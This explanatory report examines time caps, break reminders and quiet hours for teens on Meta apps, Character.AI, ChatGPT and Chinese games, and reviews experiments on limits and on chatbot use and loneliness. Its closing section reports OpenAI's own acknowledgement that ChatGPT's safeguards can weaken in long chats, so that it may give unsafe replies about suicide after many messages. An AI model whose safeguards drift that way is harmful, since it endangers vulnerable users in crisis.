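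Teens will see far more reminders before reaching the limit than they do now. Meta (2026) describes prompts after every 15 minutes of continuous use and at 60 and 90 minutes of total daily use. Counting simultaneous prompts as one, a teen who scrolls without stopping would see seven before the limit takes effect at two hours. Based on the reported trigger, a teen using ChatGPT without stopping would see the first reminder only after an hour and a half.

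The longer pauses at 60 and 90 minutes are due by late December 2026, and most of the other changes by late February 2027. If TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat all accept equivalent rules, the time limit will drop to one hour per app, and the night block will run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. The one-hour limit would halve the allowance for a teen who uses only Instagram, but wouldn't reduce it for one who splits the time evenly between Instagram and Facebook.

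Meta argues that it needs its rivals to follow because teens who reach a limit on one app "simply move to another". Meta has a commercial interest in this argument, and about $5 billion in payments depends partly on what its rivals do. But OpenAI makes a similar case against locking teens out of ChatGPT. The settlement won't test what happens when teens move to a chatbot, because its list of rivals can expand to include new social apps but excludes products whose main function is AI chat.

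Meta must give an independent auditor data on how the pauses perform, with separate results for teens who average at least 60 minutes a day and for those who average at least 90. This should produce better evidence on reminders than any of these companies has published so far, because the separate results could show whether the heaviest users cut back, which TikTok's overall average could not. However, the auditor reports to the states, and PPC Land's account mentions no duty to publish the figures.

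## Hard caps on minors' time: Character.AI, New Mexico and China

Character.AI, a New Mexico judge and the Chinese government have set time caps that minors can't dismiss and that parents have no announced way to raise. These caps are stricter than the two-hour limit Meta accepted in August 2026, which parents will be able to loosen.

### Character.AI: from an hourly notice to a ban

Character.AI lets people create AI characters and chat with them. Its first time tool was a reminder shown to all users, including adults, after an hour of chatting, according to TechRadar's *Character.AI won't let its chatbots get romantic with teenagers anymore*. The company also planned to show parents how long their children spent on the platform and which characters they talked to most.

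On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end "open-ended" chat for under-18s by 25 November. It told Fortune (2025) that, until then, it would limit them to two hours of chat a day and lower that limit over the following weeks. The statement gave no schedule for the reductions.

The first stage, a two-hour daily limit, probably affected only the heavier users. California's analysis of SB 243 cites an average of about two hours a day for Character.AI users of all ages. A teen who chatted for 20 minutes a day would have noticed nothing until the limit fell below that. Character.AI used the cap to phase chat out and did not present two hours as a safe amount.

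Character.AI based its decision on news reports, questions from regulators, and feedback from safety experts and parents. It was concerned about how open-ended chat might affect teens "even when content controls work perfectly", SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. Its reasons had little to do with how long teens chatted. If the conversation itself is the problem, better filters and shorter sessions won't remove it. But the company offered no measurements of harm, so its decision was a precaution, and other companies can learn little from it about how much chatting is too much.

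Character.AI had to work out which users were minors before it could limit them. At first it judged age by the type of character a user chose to chat with, according to EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push*. This method could easily mistake an adult who likes characters from a school drama for a minor, or a 15-year-old who talks to a historical general for an adult.

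To enforce the ban, Character.AI planned to combine its own age-checking tool with outside services such as Persona, which OpenAI also uses. If those were not enough, it might ask for a face scan or government ID, according to TechBriefly's *Character.AI to end chatbot access for users under 18* (2025).

SiliconANGLE put the number of users affected at about two million, or 10% of 20 million. Minors could still generate images and read their old chats, and the company was working on videos, stories and streams for them. Watwe reported in *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* that Meetali Jain of the Tech Justice Law Project, a legal advocacy group, complained that Character.AI had not explained what this other entertainment would involve. Jain also expected the next wave of lawsuits to concern harm to adults, whom an age limit doesn't protect.

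Character.AI does not appear to have published how many of these teens stayed, moved to another chatbot or passed as adults. If the two million had been chatting for the average two hours a day, the ban freed four million hours a day. Whether teens spent that time sleeping or using a different chatbot matters a great deal. A few weeks before the ban, Pew asked US teens which chatbots they used, so repeating the question would give a rough but useful comparison.

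### New Mexico's 90 hours a month

The New Mexico order of 6 August 2026 limits under-18s in the state to 90 hours a month on Facebook and Instagram combined, or an average of three hours a day in a 30-day month. Judge Bryan Biedscheid did not say why he chose 90. The number came from the state, which had put it in its proposed order by April, according to KVIA's *$375 Million landmark verdict against Meta; judge rejects request to postpone trial* (2026).

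The state may have taken the number from a 2023 advisory by the US Surgeon General, which warned about teens who spend more than three hours a day on social media. Biedscheid relied on the advisory for other points but did not connect it to the cap. His general reason for acting on heavy use was that, for many teens, Meta's design makes it "irresistibly compelling to start scrolling and very difficult to stop".

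The table shows how New Mexico's monthly cap differs from the daily two-hour limit in Meta's settlement with other states. The figures are for a 30-day month in which all of a teen's use counts and no parent has changed the limit.

| Usual use per day | Total in 30 days | Hours lost under New Mexico's cap | Hours lost under a two-hour daily limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 hours | 90 | 0 | 30 |
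| 4 hours 50 minutes | 145 | 55 | 85 |
| 6 hours | 180 | 90 | 120 |

The third row matches the top 1% of New Mexico teens by Facebook use. A teen in this group would run out of time on the 19th of the month and be locked out for the remaining 11 days. Under the daily limit, the same teen would lose nearly three hours every day but could return each morning.

A monthly cap suits a teen who uses Instagram heavily during a school holiday and hardly at all during exams. Like any cap on total use, it does little for sleep. Biedscheid separately ordered Meta to stop sending minors push notifications from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. and during school hours. Meta can exempt messages from people the teen is connected to, as well as urgent alerts.

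New Mexico's 90-hour cap allows more time than the settlement's limit of two hours a day, but parents can raise only the settlement's limit. New Mexico's First Judicial District Court lets parents turn public "like" counts back on but makes no such exception for the cap. It would still apply to a 17-year-old who promotes a family business on Instagram, even if her mother approved of her spending four hours a day on it.

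### How Meta would have to count

Biedscheid did not define "use" or explain how to measure it. Meta could count every minute an app is open, or it could leave out messages, as the settlement allows. A teen who scrolls for an hour a day and messages friends for three would use 120 hours a month by the first method and 30 by the second.

The order is also vague about teens with several accounts. It limits each user's time rather than each account's, so Meta should presumably add up a teen's time across accounts. But only the settlement requires Meta to look for accounts the teen has kept separate. PPC Land reports that an independent auditor will receive yearly data on how well Meta's matching works under the settlement. New Mexico asked for an outside monitor too, but Biedscheid refused, calling the state's account of what the monitor would check "extremely vague". Meta will instead report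 on its own compliance twice a year.

The cap doesn't apply to WhatsApp. Biedscheid found that the messaging service didn't contribute to the harm, because it doesn't recommend strangers or content to teens.

### What the judge declined to order

Biedscheid agreed with the state that autoplay, endless scrolling and recommendation algorithms help make Meta's apps hard to stop using. He left all of them in place for minors, for two reasons. First, they determine how people see posts, so restricting them could conflict with the First Amendment and with Section 230, which shields online services from liability for what their users post. Second, Meta's rivals use the same features, and he had authority only over Meta. He thought banning the features at one company could damage it unreasonably and that lawmakers should set rules for the whole industry.

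The second reason seems to apply to the cap as well. A teen who runs out of Instagram time on the 19th can open TikTok, and Meta loses that time to a competitor. Elsewhere in the judgment, Biedscheid predicted that strict age checks on Meta alone would "merely shift users to other, non-party platforms", but he did not discuss this risk in connection with the cap.

The free-speech distinction is stronger but still debatable. A cap leaves the feed as Meta designed it, but once a teen has used up the 90 hours, it blocks every post, which is arguably a bigger restriction on speech than switching off autoplay. Meta could raise both points on appeal.

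### Meta's objections and the appeal

Meta's best-documented objections concern age checks, not the cap. The state wanted Meta to confirm with 99% accuracy that users were at least 13. AI Law Wiki's *New Mexico v Meta Shutdown Threat 2026* (2026) reports that Meta called the state's demands "technically impractical" and said building separate apps for New Mexico made no economic or engineering sense. Meta also said in a court filing that it would have to withdraw from the state if ordered to verify ages. In Bloomberg Law's *New Mexico AG Slams Meta's Threat to Exit Over Age Verification* (2026), Attorney General Raúl Torrez replied that the dispute was "not about technological capability".

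Biedscheid mostly sided with Meta on this point. He concluded that COPPA, the federal law on children's online privacy, prevented him from ordering Meta to collect personal data from children to check their ages. He instead adopted Meta's proposals, though he called them "far from ideal or sufficient". Meta must keep improving its age estimates and treat anyone it believes to be under 18 as a minor until that person proves otherwise.

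Less than three weeks after the judgment, Meta agreed to a daily limit in most other states. That agreement makes it hard for Meta to argue that it can't measure and cap teens' time, though it could still object to running a different cap in one state.

That practical problem may lead to stricter limits for New Mexico's teens. Steven Perfrement, a lawyer for the state, told legislators that Meta would probably extend the settlement's features to New Mexico because it would struggle to separate users by state, according to Searchlight New Mexico's *Meta settles with 52 AGs for $17B*. Meta said only that the features would apply automatically in participating states. If Perfrement is right, the two-hour default would stop most teens at 60 hours a month, and the 90-hour cap would matter mainly for those whose parents had raised the daily limit.

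Meta said it would appeal but had not filed by 26 August, when the usual 30-day window was still open. It had asked to post a $1.8 billion bond to stop the state from collecting the money during an appeal. The order runs for five years, and that period pauses during an appeal if Meta posts a bond.

Meta's compliance cannot be assessed yet. Huamani and Schuettler (2026), in *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*, pointed out that Meta has no deadline for introducing the measures. Its first progress report is due on 31 December 2026, though an appeal could delay it. Because the cap has no start date, its effect cannot be measured, and evidence on whether hard caps reduce heavy use has to come from elsewhere.

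### China's limits on online games

China caps minors' time in online games nationwide. In 2019 its regulator, the National Press and Publication Administration, limited under-18s to 90 minutes a day, or three hours on holidays, and barred them from playing between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. In 2021 it restricted play to between 8 p.m. and 9 p.m. on Fridays, Saturdays, Sundays and public holidays, which cut the allowance in an ordinary week from more than ten hours to three. Game companies must register players under their real names to identify minors.

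These rules are much stricter than the break reminder in China's draft rules for chatbots, and researchers have tested whether they worked. In the main study, *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2023), David Zendle and colleagues analysed more than seven billion hours of play from over two billion accounts in China. The records came from Unity, whose software many developers use to build games.

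Zendle and colleagues found no credible evidence that heavy play became less common after the 2019 rule. An account was 1.14 times as likely to show heavy play in a given week after the rule as before it. They had decided in advance that anything smaller than a doubling was too small to matter in practice, so they did not conclude that the rule had increased heavy play. A further check on the 2021 tightening did not change the overall result.

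The study's main weakness is that the records didn't show players' ages. The rule applied only to minors, but the results combine them with adults, whose play could hide a real effect. If minors held a fifth of the heavily used accounts and the rule halved their heavy play, the total would fall by only 10%. For the total to rise by 14% instead, heavy play among adults would have to grow by 30%, which is possible but would need a separate explanation.

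The study is also limited to the "one segment" mentioned in its title. Its data came from games that used Unity's services, and the largest Chinese publishers may have enforced the rule more strictly than the smaller developers in the sample.

The missing ages also have an advantage, because Zendle and colleagues counted play on adults' accounts as well as children's. A game company that looks only at accounts registered to children will see their play fall as soon as it enforces the cap, even if the children have switched to a grandparent's account. The study's result can't show how many children evaded the rule, but it makes a large drop in children's heavy play in these games unlikely, unless adults began playing much more at the same time.

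### What a hard cap depends on

All of these caps can fail if the company doesn't identify minors or add up their use correctly, or if minors switch to another service.

| Cap | How the company identifies minors | How it adds up use | Where a minor can go instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | Its own estimate, then Persona, a face scan or ID | Not explained | Other chatbots |
| New Mexico | Meta's estimate | Across Facebook and Instagram, by an unspecified method | TikTok, YouTube or WhatsApp |
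| China, since 2021 | Real-name registration | Little need, because everyone has the same hour | An adult's account, or a game that doesn't enforce the rule |

Meta's settlement with the other states gives an idea of how accurate age checks can be. PPC Land reports that within a year, commercially available methods must misclassify no more than 3% of 13- to 15-year-olds and 10% of 16- and 17-year-olds as adults. Methods that Meta builds itself may start with error rates of 7% and 14%. New Mexico sets no such targets.

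Even a 10% error could cause the cap to miss many of the hours it is meant to prevent, because the teens misclassified as adults may be mostly the heaviest users. A 16-year-old who has just lost three hours a day on Instagram has a strong reason to pose as an adult, which someone who uses it for 20 minutes a day lacks.

Repeated attempts make this worse. If a teen had an independent 10% chance of passing as an adult each time, three attempts would give a 27% chance of passing at least once, and six would give 47%. Repeated face scans of the same person tend to give the same result, so the real chances are probably lower. Still, the settlement limits users to three attempts with each method in 24 hours and six in two years, which suggests the states and Meta expected teens to keep trying.

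China's 2021 rule mostly avoids the problem of counting a child's playing time by allowing play only at a set hour. A child with four accounts still has only the hour from eight to nine, and no company needs to know what the child played elsewhere. ChatGPT's quiet hours have the same advantage, but only within a single linked account. Under both systems, a child who is busy during the permitted time loses it.

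The hardest problem for a single company or court to solve is that teens can switch to another service. Character.AI could end only its own chats, and Biedscheid had authority only over Meta. A teen who wants to talk to a chatbot at midnight has many to choose from. OpenAI's argument against locking teens out of ChatGPT is strongest on this point, although nobody has shown how often teens switch, because there is no data on where Character.AI's teens went.

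The limits in California's Adam's Law will apply to every companion chatbot in the state from July 2027, but each company has to count only the time a teen spends on its own chatbots. A teen who uses up two hours on ChatGPT could spend two more on each of two other companies' chatbots, for six hours in a day, without any of the companies breaking the law.

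## Experiments on reminders and time limits

Nobody appears to have published a controlled trial of break reminders or quiet hours in a chatbot. The closest evidence comes from experiments with social media and phone apps, mostly on adults. Several include a comparison group without the tool, which OpenAI's figures on its own reminders lack.

### Limits that adults set for themselves

In the largest of these experiments, *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song tracked 1,933 American adults with Android phones between April and July 2020. They recruited through Facebook and Instagram adverts that didn't mention phone use, so they were not selecting people who wanted help with it. Participants installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. At the start, they spent an average of 153 minutes a day on these six.

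The researchers gave a random 60% of participants a tool that let them set a daily time limit for each app and closed the app when the time ran out. Nobody had to use it, but 89% set limits tight enough to cut into their usual use. Over 12 weeks, people with the tool spent 22 fewer minutes a day (16% less) on the six apps than people without it.

Participants would have saved 53 minutes a day across all their apps if they had kept to the limits they chose. They saved less mainly because most of them could snooze a limit and carry on. The researchers randomly assigned participants to groups that could resume immediately, resume after two, five or 20 minutes, or not snooze at all.

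Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) explained the reason for the wait in a later policy brief, *Digital addiction*. If temptation passes quickly, people who must decide now whether to use an app in two minutes will make a choice closer to what they would have planned. A strict limit, however, may lead people to abandon the tool. The three and two other researchers are still working on the comparison between waits. Their results could help OpenAI decide whether to add a short wait to ChatGPT's pop-up, which a teen can currently dismiss in about a second.

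### Separating habit from a lack of self-control

A teen might chat for two hours a night because weeks of doing so have made it a habit, or because she wants to stop at nine but can't. Allcott and colleagues tested these two explanations separately.

To test for habit, the researchers paid a random quarter of participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use of the six apps over three weeks. Their use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. After the payments stopped, these participants still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the comparison group for the next three weeks, and 12 minutes less for the three weeks after that. This suggests that habit plays a part, since without it, use should have returned to normal as soon as the payments stopped.

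The limits were a test of self-control, because a tool that will block people later is no use to someone who always stops when they planned to. Most participants used the limits, and on average they were willing to give up $4.20 to keep them for three more weeks.

The researchers then combined the two results in a model. In it, past use builds up a stock of habit that makes later use more attractive:

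next period's habit = ρ × (current habit + current use)

The number ρ is at least 0 and less than 1. At 0, past use has no effect, and higher values make habits last longer. A second number, γ, measures temptation, the extra appeal an app has in the moment but not when people plan ahead. Removing temptation directly cuts use by 22 minutes a day, the amount the limits saved. Lower use then weakens the habit, which cuts use further. The estimated total reduction in the long run is 48 minutes a day, or 31%. This estimate depends on the model's assumptions about how habits fade, while the 22 minutes was measured.

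If chatting with ChatGPT is habit-forming in the same way, a month of quiet hours before exams could lower a teen's use for several weeks afterwards.

### When a limit becomes an allowance

Some time limits do not reduce use, and some even increase it. The psychologist Jacqueline Nesi, in *Are screen time limits backfiring?*, described ten experiments that Silverman, Srna and Etkin ran with adults and released in 2023. In one, nearly 300 people used TikTok for two days, set a limit with TikTok's own tool, and used the app for two more days. In the others, more than 3,000 people divided five or six minutes between something fun, such as browsing Pinterest, and a dull paid task. Some first set a limit on the fun activity.

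In nearly all the experiments, the limits made no difference or increased the time people spent on the fun activity. The researchers' explanation is that once people had budgeted three minutes for Pinterest, they felt free to spend all three. In one experiment, 51% of people thought the limit was reducing their use, and only 8% correctly said it was increasing it.

Limits reduced use only when they were very low. In the TikTok test, 45% of people chose a 60-minute limit, although most of them had been using the app for less than that. Only those who chose the lowest option, 40 minutes, cut their use. They may have been more motivated, but in a final experiment, people were randomly assigned to choose from either high or low limits, and the low limits reduced use.

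These results fit with the 16% drop among the Android users, who had help choosing limits that matched their ideal use and whose tool closed the app. A reminder set above a person's normal use can't reduce that use, and it may suggest that any smaller amount is fine. California's two-hour default for chatbots will be at least eight times the average that OpenAI reports for teens. A student with a chemistry question is unlikely to keep chatting just to use up the allowance, but a teen who chats for fun might treat two hours as normal. The laboratory tasks lasted only minutes, so they are weak evidence for either case.

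TikTok's own reminders may have a similar side effect. The University of Mississippi's *Efforts to Reduce TikTok Screen Time Often Increase Usage* (2025) describes a study of TikTok's break reminders and daily limits by Christopher Newman and Emma Galvan. Users who were less sceptical of advertising opened the app more often and stayed longer, apparently because the tools made TikTok seem more sincere. More sceptical users mostly ignored the prompts. Galvan noted that children and adolescents tend to be less sceptical than adults. The university wrote that some users may spend hours longer online, but did not give the average increase or the number of people studied, so it is hard to judge how common such large increases are.

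Simply asking people to cut back achieves very little. The Association for Psychological Science's *For Young Adults, Limiting Social Media Use Doesn’t Improve Well-Being* describes Bradley and colleagues' four studies of iPhone users, mostly students and other young adults. In the first three, with 644 participants, the researchers asked a randomly chosen group to limit social media to about 30 minutes a day for three weeks. Only 10% of the 346 people in that group who sent in later data kept to the limit for even one week.

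The fourth study, of 229 people, raised the target to an hour and added daily reminders. More than half of those asked to cut back did not meet the target on any of the 21 days, and their use did not fall significantly compared with the control group's. Daily messages are a weaker test of reminders than prompts during a long session would be, but the result gives little reason to expect much from a reminder alone.

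### Interruptions before an app opens

When a user tries to open an app they have chosen to restrict, the app one sec shows a pop-up that asks them to reconsider, makes them wait briefly and lets them cancel. Grüning, Riedel and Lorenz-Spreen (2023), in *Directing smartphone use through the self-nudge app one sec*, followed 280 users for six weeks. Users decided not to open the restricted app in 36% of their attempts. By the end, they also tried to open the apps 37% less often than in the first week. Together, the two changes cut openings by 57%.

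This part of the study compared users with their own earlier behaviour, without a control group. People may install such an app after a week of unusually heavy use, in which case their use would probably have fallen anyway. Riedel also developed one sec, so he had an interest in the result.

A second experiment, with 500 people choosing whether to watch social media clips, tested the parts of the pop-up separately. The option to turn back had the strongest effect and the wait also helped, but the message asking people to reconsider did not. OpenAI's 2025 sample pop-up has a message, but no wait and no button clearly labelled as an exit. It therefore relies mostly on the part that did not help in this experiment, though interrupting a chat may have some effect by itself.

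An interruption at the start may work differently from one after 90 minutes. *Self-Control in Cyberspace* (2019), a review of digital self-control tools, draws on dual systems theory, which distinguishes automatic behaviour from deliberate choice. People often open Instagram without deciding to, and a pop-up at that moment makes them decide. They also haven't started anything they would have to leave unfinished. A teen who has been using ChatGPT for 90 minutes may have a half-finished essay on the screen or be partway through describing a fight with a friend. But the teen may also be tired by then and glad of a reason to stop.

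Moving ChatGPT's reminder to the start of each session would probably annoy many users for little benefit. A student who opens it 12 times in an evening to check maths answers would have to dismiss 12 pop-ups, even though none of those visits is long.

### Reminders during use

A trial of the app Wellspent comes closest to testing ChatGPT's kind of reminder. In *Promoting Self-Regulated Social Media Use on Smartphones With a Mobile Intervention App*, Mertens, Brockmeier and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 70 adult iPhone users to use Wellspent or to carry on as usual. Users chose a period of continuous use, such as ten minutes, after which Wellspent filled the screen with a message offering the choice to quit or continue. It then repeated the message at an interval they had also chosen.

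The researchers estimated that the reminders reduced daily time on each person's most problematic app by about 29 minutes over three weeks. Only 45 people supplied the screen-time data. The reminder group's average use fell from 77 to 46 minutes, while the control group's rose from 59 to 63. The reminder group started higher, so part of its drop may have been a return to normal. One researcher was affiliated with the company that makes Wellspent.

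Still, the result suggests that reminders people can dismiss can reduce use, at least for a few weeks. But Wellspent showed 19,522 reminders in the second week, or about 80 a day for each of the 35 people in the group. Some may have been errors, since participants complained that reminders came back after they had dismissed them.

A teen on ChatGPT would rarely see more than a few reminders a day, and OpenAI, not the teen, chooses when they appear. The reminders also come late in a session, which limits how much time they can save. A reminder at 90 minutes can cut at most ten minutes from what would have been a 100-minute chat, unless it also affects later sessions.

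### Whether people learn to ignore prompts

The effects faded little in these trials, but none of the trials lasted long. Limits on Android phones still cut use by 19 minutes a day in the 12th week, compared with an average of 22 minutes over the whole period. Users of one sec made fewer attempts to open their chosen apps as the weeks passed.

In the Wellspent trial, people stopped using the app within a minute of 33% of reminders in the second week and 34% in the third. However, the third week was voluntary, and only 25 people (78%) kept using Wellspent. If those who left were the ones who found the reminders annoying, the reminders could have become less effective even though the percentage held steady.

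Twelve weeks is also short compared with the years a 13-year-old may spend using ChatGPT. Its reminders might stay effective because they are rare and most teens will get little practice at dismissing them, but the heaviest users will get far more practice.

### Where the saved time goes

Limits on one set of apps push some use onto others. The Android experiment measured this for both the limits and the payments.

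| Change in minutes per day | Limits | Payments |
|---|---|---|
| The six apps on the phone | −22 | −56 |
| Other apps on the phone | +12 | No detectable change |
| The six apps on other devices, by participants' own estimate | +4 | −8 |

The limits reduced total use by only about six minutes a day, based on the sum of the first column. This figure is rough because the last row depends on people's memories and the rows cover slightly different periods. Allcott and colleagues could not explain why the payments caused so much less switching than the limits did.

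The comparison only partly supports OpenAI's argument that a teen who is locked out of ChatGPT may open another chatbot, since about half of the time saved on the six apps did not move to other apps on the phone. The share that moves could be higher for ChatGPT, because another chatbot is a close substitute for a teen who wants help with an essay.

### Scheduled blocks and parents' rules

The best recent evidence on teenagers comes from a pilot that the British government commissioned. Savanta's *Social Media Intervention Research 2026* (2026) is based on interviews with 309 teens aged 13 to 17 in England, and their parents, before and after a month of restrictions in May 2026. One group had a limit of 15 minutes a day on each app. A second had a curfew from 9 p.m. to 7 a.m., much like ChatGPT's quiet hours. A third deleted the apps, and a control group changed nothing. The restrictions covered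 Snapchat, TikTok, Instagram, Facebook, X and Reddit.

Families found the curfew easiest to enforce, partly because the phone applied it automatically. It also produced the most consistent reports of better sleep, and many families kept it after the study. The 15-minute limit had the worst compliance, because time often ran out in the middle of a conversation with friends. California's one-hour session limit for chatbots could cause similar frustration, though less often.

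The curfew left daytime use largely unchanged. Many teens used the apps more before 9 p.m. or early in the morning, and some switched to a laptop or an old phone. Quiet hours that a parent sets on ChatGPT would probably have the same effects, and would be more likely to improve sleep than to reduce total use.

Savanta did not design the pilot to measure cause and effect. Families were assigned to groups partly by preference, and some later switched. Savanta also relied on what teens and parents said, without checking their phones. Families were paid to take part, which may have made them more willing to put up with the rules. But the teens' friends had no restrictions, so the month may have felt lonelier than it would under a rule for everyone.

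Other research is less encouraging about sleep. *Influence of parental rules about screen electronic device use in the evening*, a study of adolescents, found no significant link between a fixed time for putting devices away and longer sleep. Teens slept longer if their parents kept phones out of the bedroom or banned them for the whole evening. The study did not assign rules at random, so stricter families may differ in other ways. Even so, the results suggest a weakness of quiet hours, which block ChatGPT from a set time, such as 10 p.m., but don't keep the phone and its other apps out of the bedroom.

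Vu and Tagliabue (2025), in *Active nudging towards digital well-being*, tried a wider block with young adults, combining the iPhone's scheduled Downtime with limits on individual apps. After a week, the block had not significantly reduced screen time compared with tracking use alone, although people with the block delayed sleep less often. With only 17 participants, the trial could easily have missed a real reduction.

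Family agreements did no better in the one trial described in *Problematic Social Media Use Interventions for Mental Health Outcomes in Adolescents*. Teens whose families drew up a media plan showed no significant change in media use, sleep, physical activity or depression. The Family Online Safety Institute's founder has recommended a similar agreement to parents of ChatGPT users. Such an agreement may help a family discuss the rules, but it may not reduce use.

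### How far the results apply to ChatGPT

Most of these experiments tested adults. The Android study included nobody under 18, though its results were similar for participants under 30, whose average age was 24. Allcott and colleagues think teens may form habits more easily and be less aware of their own lack of self-control, which would make limits more useful to them. But the researchers also think teens may not much want to limit themselves. If so, we can't infer much about how many teens would set a limit from the 89% of adults who did, and a parent may have to set it for them.

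A limit set by a parent could also work differently from the limits the adults chose for themselves. Quiet hours have no snooze button, which should make them stronger, but a teen who resents them has more reason than the adults did to look for a workaround.

Whether people want to cut back also depends on the app. When Allcott and colleagues asked participants how much they would ideally use each app, they wanted to use Facebook 22% less on average, but wanted no change for email, news and maps. ChatGPT could fall into either group. A teen who uses it to understand a history chapter may not want to cut back, while one who chats until 1 a.m. out of boredom may. OpenAI could ask teens the same question, separately for homework and for casual chats. If few of them wanted to cut back on either, there would be less reason to expect them to act on a reminder.

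Spending less time on an app also doesn't reliably make people feel better. In the Android experiment, the payments raised a combined measure of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, a small improvement that came mainly from better concentration. The limits raised it by 0.04, too little to distinguish from chance. Wellspent's users reported less problematic phone use, but Mertens and colleagues found no significant improvement in problematic social media use. An earlier analysis of the same trial found no significant improvement in overall well-being. Bradley and colleagues asked young adults to cut back, and they felt no better than the control group, but so few complied that the trial provides little evidence about the effect of using social media less.

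Both the limits and the payments reduced specific complaints, such as losing sleep because of the phone or using it longer than intended. Parents who try quiet hours will learn more from whether their teen sleeps better and finds it easier to stop than from the number of minutes saved.

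## Studies of heavy chatbot use and well-being

Whether breaks from ChatGPT help teenagers depends on how long use affects them. A break could prevent some loneliness if long chats cause it, but it wouldn't make people less lonely if they chat for longer because they are already lonely. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab examined this question in two linked studies released in March 2025.

### A month of ChatGPT

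The first study, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), was a randomised trial. The researchers asked adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and 981 people, with an average age of 40, finished. They randomly assigned each person to text only, a neutral voice, or a more expressive voice meant to be engaging. They also randomly assigned each person a daily personal prompt (such as reflecting on what they were grateful for), a daily impersonal prompt (such as how historical events shaped modern technology), or a free choice of topic. This made nine groups of about 109 people each.

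Participants answered questionnaires on four outcomes. The last column shows how people who chatted more each day compared with the others at the end of the month.

| Outcome | What it covers | Scale | People who chatted more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | Feeling isolated, however many people someone sees | 1 to 4 | Lonelier |
| Socialising | Contact with family and friends | 0 to 5 | Socialised less |
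| Emotional dependence | Distress when away from the chatbot, and a feeling of needing it | 1 to 5 | More dependent |
| Problematic use | Excessive or compulsive use that causes trouble elsewhere | 1 to 5 | More problematic |

The first version of the paper also reported differences between the assigned groups, including less loneliness among people who used voice than among those who typed. In a revised version, Fang and colleagues detected no significant effects from either the type of chatbot or the type of conversation. The only link that remained was with time, as people who chose to chat for longer did worse whichever group they were in.

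Participants in the trial chatted for an average of 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged 28. ChatGPT's break reminder reportedly appears at 90 minutes, so the trial provides little evidence about the people who would see it most often. Dependence and problematic use were rare. After the first week, the average scores were 1.45 for dependence and 1.20 for problematic use, both close to the bottom of their scales.

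The second study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), covered ordinary ChatGPT use. The researchers ran automated classifiers over more than three million conversations to find signs of emotional use, such as a user seeking support or ChatGPT calling someone by a pet name. No one at OpenAI read the chats. The researchers paid special attention to "power users", who had ranked among the top 1,000 for voice messages on at least one day.

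Even among about 6,000 of these heavy users, most rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers for signs of emotional use. Emotional use was concentrated in the top tenth of users, and a few people showed a given sign in more than half of their conversations. Over the study period, emotional use stayed level or fell for most users and rose for a small group.

### Why time may not be the cause

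The researchers assigned voices and topics at random, but participants chose how long to chat, and how they already felt could have affected that choice. Someone whose partner moves out in the second week may see fewer people, feel lonelier and talk to ChatGPT more. The data would look the same as if ChatGPT had caused the loneliness. Fang and colleagues adjusted for each person's starting scores, but that doesn't account for later events.

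The trial data contain some evidence of this. People who socialised less at the start went on to use ChatGPT slightly more, with a correlation of −0.09 (0 means no link, and −1 means a perfect inverse one). The correlation between longer use and a change in socialising was stronger, at −0.22. Time spent using ChatGPT statistically accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that change (−0.22 squared).

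In ordinary use, voice conversations triggered most of the classifiers three to ten times as often as text conversations. But when the trial assigned people to voice or text, Phang and colleagues found no clear evidence that voice users talked more emotionally. They concluded that people who want an emotional conversation tend to choose voice. These people may also choose to talk for longer.

The trial allows a rough test of whether more time chatting is itself harmful. People with the engaging voice chatted for 6.2 minutes a day, about 40% longer than the 4.4 minutes of people with text. Participants were assigned at random, so earlier loneliness can't explain the extra time. If that time did serious harm, the engaging-voice group should have ended up worse off, but the revised analysis found no significant difference. The test is weak because the gap was under two minutes a day and an engaging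 voice could have benefits that offset some harm.

On average, participants were slightly less lonely at the end of the month but socialised less. Every group used a chatbot, so the time of year could explain both changes. MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI Study Finds Links Between ChatGPT Use and Loneliness* reports that Fang was wary of people concluding that more use necessarily does harm. A better test would recruit people who already chat for hours and limit chatbot use for a randomly chosen half, as researchers have done with social media.

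404 Media described two later studies from another laboratory, one that followed people for longer and one that compared chatbots with human company. In the first, researchers checked in with more than 2,000 people every three months for a year and found that those who reported more chatbot use also tended to be lonelier. A year is long enough for slow changes to appear, but participants again chose how much to chat.

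In the other study, a trial with new college students, texting with a random person significantly reduced loneliness and talking to a chatbot did not, though this doesn't show that chatbots make anyone lonelier. The result suggests that the value of a break from ChatGPT depends on what the teen does instead. Messaging a classmate may help a teen feel better, while scrolling through TikTok may not.

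### Safeguards that weaken in long chats

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) acknowledges that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT may correctly point to a hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but after many messages it might give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. This is a reason for breaks that doesn't apply to video feeds, and it would apply even if long use had no effect on anyone's mood. For a teen in crisis, such a failure is much more serious than a small rise in loneliness.

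OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) reported progress, putting the reliability of the company's latest models in long conversations at over 95%. OpenAI tested them on difficult cases chosen because they were likely to go wrong. It didn't say whether it was counting replies or whole conversations. If it was counting replies, and each had an independent 5% chance of failing, a chat with ten risky messages would have about a 40% chance of at least one bad reply.

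OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) reported further gains in long chats, with safe responses rising by 50% in test cases about suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases about harming others. OpenAI gave no starting rates, but the rate for suicide and self-harm must have started at 67% or lower to rise by half without exceeding 100%. The May tests must have been harder than the October one, or have measured something different, because OpenAI's models had supposedly passed 95% by then. OpenAI designed and ran both sets of tests itself.

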